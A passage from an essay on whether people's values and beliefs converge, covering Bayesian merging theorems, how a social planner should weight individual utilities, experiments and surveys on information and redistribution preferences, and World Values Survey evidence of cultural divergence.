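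The example of the two gentlemen shows why it helps to wait until opinions merge. Suppose they fence many practice bouts and come to agree on the first gentleman's chance of winning. The second wants the duel as long as he has any chance of winning, while the first wants it only if his own chance is above 5/6. If they agree that the first's chance is 0.5, he withdraws and their unanimity ends. If they agree on 0.9, both still want to fight, and the planner who averages their utilities now agrees, because the duel's average expected utility is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, which is positive.

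Pivato and Tchouante reach a similar result by choosing the bets more carefully. Two people with very different forecasts of tomorrow's temperature will still nearly agree that its fourth decimal place is equally likely to be any digit. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree on the odds at a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it moves. If the Pareto principle applies only to bets of this kind, in the limit where people's probabilities become equal, then the planner's utility must again be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The result does not restrict the planner's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante think this is right, because they see how to combine values, but not how to combine beliefs, as an ethical question.

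### Where the weights come from

The Pareto principle and evidence about horses, however much there is, do not determine the weights. When the chance of a cure is 0.8, a planner who gives Lena and Marc equal weight operates, but one who gives Marc three times Lena's weight does not. Both planners respect every preference that Lena and Marc share, and evidence from future horses cannot show that either is wrong. The theorem in Pivato and Tchouante's paper even allows some people a weight of zero.

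Equal weights give the lame horse 7.5, but this value depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. We could just as well halve all of Marc's numbers. Adding them to Lena's then gives 15 for a healthy horse, 10.5 for a lame one and 0 for a dead one, which puts the lame horse at 7 on the planner's scale of 0 to 10. If the operation has a 0.72 chance of success, a planner who values the lame horse at 7 would operate, and one who values it at 7.5 would not.

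One convention is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. This makes the weights definite, but it gives someone who barely cares about the outcome as much influence as someone whose happiness depends on it. Evidence about how strongly people feel could help a planner who had already decided that stronger feelings should count for more. That decision is a value judgement on which Lena and Marc may disagree.

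In one kind of model, evidence does change the weights. *Servant of Many Masters* considers an AI system that acts for several people with different priors. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that fixed weights are generally not Pareto-optimal in that case, meaning that another policy could look better to everyone at the start. To see why, suppose the system maximises a weighted sum of Paula's and Quinn's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own prior. Each prior also determines how much every possible future counts in that person's expectation. After the system has observed a record E, their utilities therefore count in the ratio

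w₁ × P₁(E) : w₂ × P₂(E)

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁(E) and P₂(E) are the probabilities that Paula's and Quinn's priors gave to E. If the starting weights are equal and Paula's prior gave the record four times the probability that Quinn's did, the system gives her wishes four times the weight of his from then on.

The paper compares this to settling a bet. Paula and Quinn both accept the arrangement in advance because each expects to gain influence from it, so their agreement is spurious by Mongin's standard. Someone also still has to choose the starting weights, since the evidence only multiplies them.

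## Experiments and surveys: shared information and people's values

In a model, we can write down people's priors and utilities, but researchers who study real people have to infer them from what people say and do. In a laboratory, they can give everyone the same prior and control the evidence, but usually only for artificial questions. In a survey, they can ask about people's actual values, but they can't control what people already believe or what else they hear.

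### Agreement in the laboratory

In the experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), subjects received a private signal about one unknown and then public signals about another. The best choice depended on both unknowns. In such cases, shared evidence can move the opinions of perfect reasoners further apart.

Suppose a prize is behind the left door if two coins show the same face, and behind the right door otherwise. Greta has a private hint that the first coin is heads, and Joel has one that it is tails. Each hint has a 2/3 chance of being right. At first, both give the left door a probability of 1/2, because they know nothing about the second coin. When they learn publicly that the second coin is heads, Greta's probability rises to 2/3 and Joel's falls to 1/3.

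Greta and Joel can resolve this by watching each other. If she bets on the left door and he bets on the right, each can work out the other's hint. The hints cancel out, and both return to a probability of 1/2.

The subjects in the experiment also had enough information to reach agreement, but kept disagreeing. They discounted information when they had to infer it from other people's actions, but not when they saw it directly. The paper suggests that they were too sceptical of other people's ability to make decisions.

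Such scepticism can easily keep people from agreeing. Suppose Greta thinks that Joel bets at random half the time. He then bets on the right door with probability 5/12 if the first coin is heads and 7/12 if it is tails. His bet multiplies her odds on the left door by 5/7 instead of 1/2, so she gives that door a probability of 59 per cent. If Joel is equally suspicious of her, he gives it 41 per cent, and they still prefer different doors.

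This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, whose assumptions exclude such suspicions. Bosworth and Taylor thought exchanging only conclusions would be enough, but the experiment weakens the practical case for that, since real listeners may need to see the evidence.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023), in *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, studied subjects who updated their beliefs on a series of public signals. Perfect Bayesians with the same prior would never disagree in this situation. The subjects did disagree, and the average subject underestimated by how much, whatever their cognitive ability. Those with higher ability perceived less disagreement. People who wrongly think they agree do not have common knowledge of their posteriors, and they have little reason to compare their beliefs.

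Experimenters usually reward every subject for being right, which gives them all the same goal. Such an experiment can't produce a dispute like Lena and Marc's over the lame horse, in which people agree about the chances but want different things.

### Telling people about inequality

Other experimenters give people facts about a political question and then ask what they want done about it. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues report surveys of about 4,000 Americans between January 2011 and August 2012. They recruited most respondents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the country.

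About half of the respondents, chosen at random, received information before answering questions. They could enter their household income to see where it placed them in the national distribution and what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. They also saw that the economy had grown faster in periods when top tax rates were high and that the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, affected only the largest 0.1 per cent of estates.

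The table compares the two groups. The last column shows the effect of the information divided by the difference between liberals and conservatives who did not receive it.

| | Without the information | Effect of the information | Effect as a share of the liberal–conservative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% agree | +12.0 points | 54% |
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% agree | +10.4 points | 36% |
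| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74.0% agree | +5.0 points | 11% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% agree | +3.3 points | 10% |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points | 9% |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% agree | +35.7 points | 204% |

The information changed views about inequality much more than it changed most policy preferences. It had no significant effect on support for food stamps or on how people planned to vote in the 2012 presidential election.

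The first row measures a factual belief. The second is harder to classify. Someone may call inequality more serious because they have learned that it is larger, or because it now bothers them more.

The last column reports the average movement, so it doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives moved closer together, which is what a merging theorem is about. If the information had raised both groups' concern by ten points, the difference between them would not have changed.

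### Why the estate tax was different

Most people had been badly wrong about who pays the estate tax. In a later experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues with 1,777 people, only 12 per cent of those who weren't given the information picked the right answer when asked what share of people who die are subject to it. Someone who opposes the tax because they think it takes ordinary families' homes can change their mind without changing their final values, as Ann did about the dam.

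But correcting the mistake was only part of the explanation. Some people in this experiment read four neutral sentences about the tax, while others saw a picture of a mansion and a remark that the tax can help give everyone a fair start.

| | No information | Neutral version | Emotional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew how few people pay the tax | 12% | 50% | 44% |
| Wanted to raise it | 21% | 32% | 50% |

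The neutral version taught the fact to slightly more people, but the emotional version won far more support. Much of the emotional version's effect therefore probably came from something other than the fact. It may have reminded people of a value they already held, given them an argument about fairness, or put them in a certain mood.

A month after one round of the original survey, the researchers contacted its 1,039 respondents again, and 145 answered. Among these people, the information had originally raised support for a higher estate tax by 34 points, and the effect was now 20 points. An ideal Bayesian reasoner doesn't forget evidence, so its effect on their probabilities lasts unless new evidence reverses it. With only 145 people, the estimate of how much the effect faded is very rough.

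Earlier experiments gave mixed results, according to Kuziemko and colleagues. In one, poor people who learned their true place in the income distribution became more supportive of antipoverty policies, because most had overestimated their relative income. In another, giving the correct figures to people with wildly inaccurate beliefs about welfare recipients and welfare spending did not change their preferences.

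### Five voters who don't change their minds

When people's beliefs change and their policy preferences barely move, fixed values might explain their disagreement, but other explanations fit equally well.

Suppose voters favour a higher tax on the rich when w × s × t exceeds 3, where w is how much they care about reducing inequality, s is how severe they think it is, and t is the probability they give to the government using the money well. New figures suggest that inequality is twice as severe as they had thought.

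| Voter | w | t | s before and after | w × s × t before and after | Favours the tax before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares little about inequality | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2, 4 | 0.8, 1.6 | no, no |
| Distrusts the government | 2 | 0.2 | 2, 4 | 0.8, 1.6 | no, no |
| Doubts the figures | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2, 2.2 | 2.4, 2.6 | no, no |
| Needs slightly more persuading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2, 4 | 1.4, 2.9 | no, no |
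| Already favours the tax | 2 | 0.8 | 2, 4 | 3.2, 6.4 | yes, yes |

The first two voters would give the same answer about the tax whatever they learned about inequality, because the product of w and t is 0.4 for both. But the second cares about inequality as much as the voter who supports the tax, so evidence that the government spends money well could bring those two into agreement. The third voter might read that inequality has grown and repeat this to a researcher, while privately discounting the figures as Ines and Omar discounted the drug studies.

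Kuziemko and colleagues found evidence that people like the second voter are common. In their sample, 89 per cent agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. In another experiment, the researchers asked some people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. These questions lowered people's trust in government without significantly changing their views on how much inequality or poverty there was. Support fell for every policy to reduce poverty except the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to hand out money.

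The information about inequality had lowered trust in government, from about 16 per cent to 13 per cent. In the table's terms, it raised s and lowered t, so the two effects partly offset each other.

Some people may also have cared about poverty without connecting it to particular policies. An emotional appeal about a family at the poverty line made people more concerned but hardly affected their policy preferences. When the researchers also showed what such a family receives from programmes like food stamps, support rose for the minimum wage and for most of the other programmes. Kuziemko and colleagues don't regard these explanations as definitive. None of the experiments measured w separately, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining disagreement came from final values.

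### Forty years of the World Values Survey

A fifteen-minute experiment may be too short to change anyone's values. The World Values Survey has collected people's views on religion, family, morality and politics in many countries since 1981. In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026), Talhelm discusses Jackson and Medvedev's analysis of the 40 value questions included in every wave of the survey. The analysis covers about 406,000 people in 76 countries up to 2022.

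For each question and wave, Jackson and Medvedev calculated every country's average answer and then the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how far apart the countries are. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. According to Talhelm, the variation across all 40 rose by 28 per cent.

The largest increases in variation were on questions about tolerance and individual freedom. Variation rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia, and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

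Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. Divergence was also fastest in the earlier waves. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew further apart between the first two decades, but not significantly so between the last two. Disagreement within countries rose in some countries and fell in others.

### Moving in the same direction

Other researchers have used the same survey to argue that cultures are becoming more alike. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites a study by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards individualist values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011.

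Two societies can both become more tolerant while the gap between them grows. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap therefore grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Countries can also move in opposite directions and end up closer together. The share of people in Hong Kong who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 per cent over the same period, while in Canada it fell from 53 to 47 per cent. Talhelm uses this example to show that similar economic growth can affect cultures differently, but on this question the gap between the two places shrank from 34 points to 5.

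The results also depend on the choice of countries and questions. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compares surveys from 1995–1998 and 2010–2014 in 18 countries chosen to represent the world's cultural variety. It finds that countries generally shifted towards the traits of rich Western countries and converged on the qualities parents want in their children. Jackson and Medvedev covered more countries over a longer period and found that countries diverged on at least one of those qualities, obedience.

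Talhelm suggests that modernization can give people the resources to pursue what their culture already valued. He tests this in China, where growing rice required more cooperation between farmers than growing wheat. He measures collectivism with census data, such as how many people live in three-generation households rather than alone. The correlation between collectivism and a province's history of rice farming was 0.18 in 1982, which was not statistically significant, and 0.38 in 2020. Incomes had grown enormously in both rice and wheat provinces, and slightly more in the rice provinces. China has only about thirty provinces, so both correlations are imprecise.

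If Talhelm is right, growing differences in how people live needn't mean that their final values have diverged. Two people who are too poor to live alone will both live with their parents. Once both can afford a flat, we may discover that only one of them wanted to live with their parents. Forethought's hedonist, who supports the same hospitals as everyone else, is a similar case.

### What the survey questions measure

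Comparing countries' answers assumes that a question measures the same thing in every country. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that failing the standard statistical tests of this assumption is inconclusive and has little practical importance. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that several of their main arguments are conceptually and statistically mistaken.

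The questions about children pose another difficulty because people choose at most five qualities from a list. A parent who comes to think responsibility is important may drop obedience from her five while valuing it as much as before.

Her answer also depends on her beliefs. She may want her son to be obedient because she expects him to work beside her on a farm with dangerous machinery, and stop caring about obedience once she expects him to work in an office. In both cases, her final value could be his safety and success. Similarly, people may disagree about whether divorce is justifiable because they disagree about how it affects children. The survey can therefore record a change in "values" when only instrumental preferences have changed.

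The survey samples different people each time, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. A country's average will also shift if older people die and younger people with other views replace them.

### Contact is not shared evidence

Trade, travel and the internet expanded greatly between 1981 and 2022, but contact between countries doesn't satisfy the conditions of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Contact doesn't ensure that people observe the same stream of evidence, so any divergence in their values over this period doesn't contradict the theorem.

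People in Canada and Hong Kong can use the same internet without making the same observations, since they choose what to read and watch, and governments block some of it. Even when they see the same film, they may disagree about what it is evidence for, as when one viewer sees a daughter bravely leaving home and another sees her abandoning her parents. Much of what people learn through contact with foreigners is about what those foreigners value. Someone can learn exactly what another person wants without coming to want it, as Ben did when he learned from Ann's votes what she wanted.

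Contact can even make people more attached to their differences. Talhelm describes Samuel Huntington's argument that meeting other civilizations makes people more aware of their own, and Marilynn Brewer's theory that people need to feel distinct as well as to belong. DeGroot's averaging model can't represent people who move away from foreigners' positions, because its weights are never negative.

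Education might seem like a form of shared evidence. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2026) reports that Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed World Values Survey data from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. Their paper, *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026), finds that more educated people have values closer to those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Income did not show the same pattern, and education did not bring people significantly closer to the values of China, Russia or India.

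A defender of convergence could argue that education gives people evidence and that Western values fit the evidence better. Schools and universities may also pass on the values of the countries whose institutions and textbooks they copy, which would be influence of the kind DeGroot modelled rather than shared evidence. People who already held Western values might also stay in education longer.

The divergence in the World Values Survey is therefore not a counterexample to the merging theorems, and convergence would not have confirmed them. But the divergence is evidence against the looser prediction that trade, wealth and contact alone will bring the world's values together within a few decades.

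### Separating values from beliefs

A better test of value convergence would be to ask people about cases in which the facts are fixed. Researchers could ask Ann and Ben how they would vote if a flood were certain, before and after they shared their evidence and arguments. In a study of inequality, researchers could describe everyone's income and way of life in two imaginary societies and ask people to choose between them. If learning about the United States changed that choice, it would be hard to attribute the change to beliefs about American politicians. Researchers could then check whether people had moved closer together and whether the change lasted.

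People might still bring their own assumptions to the imaginary case, for example that nobody would work hard in the more equal society. A short experiment also couldn't distinguish someone with a closed mind from someone who needs a great deal of evidence. Someone who initially gives a rival view of what is good a probability of one in a million will still give it only about one in a thousand after ten intuitions that each double the odds. That person would probably give a researcher the same answer as someone who had ruled the view out.
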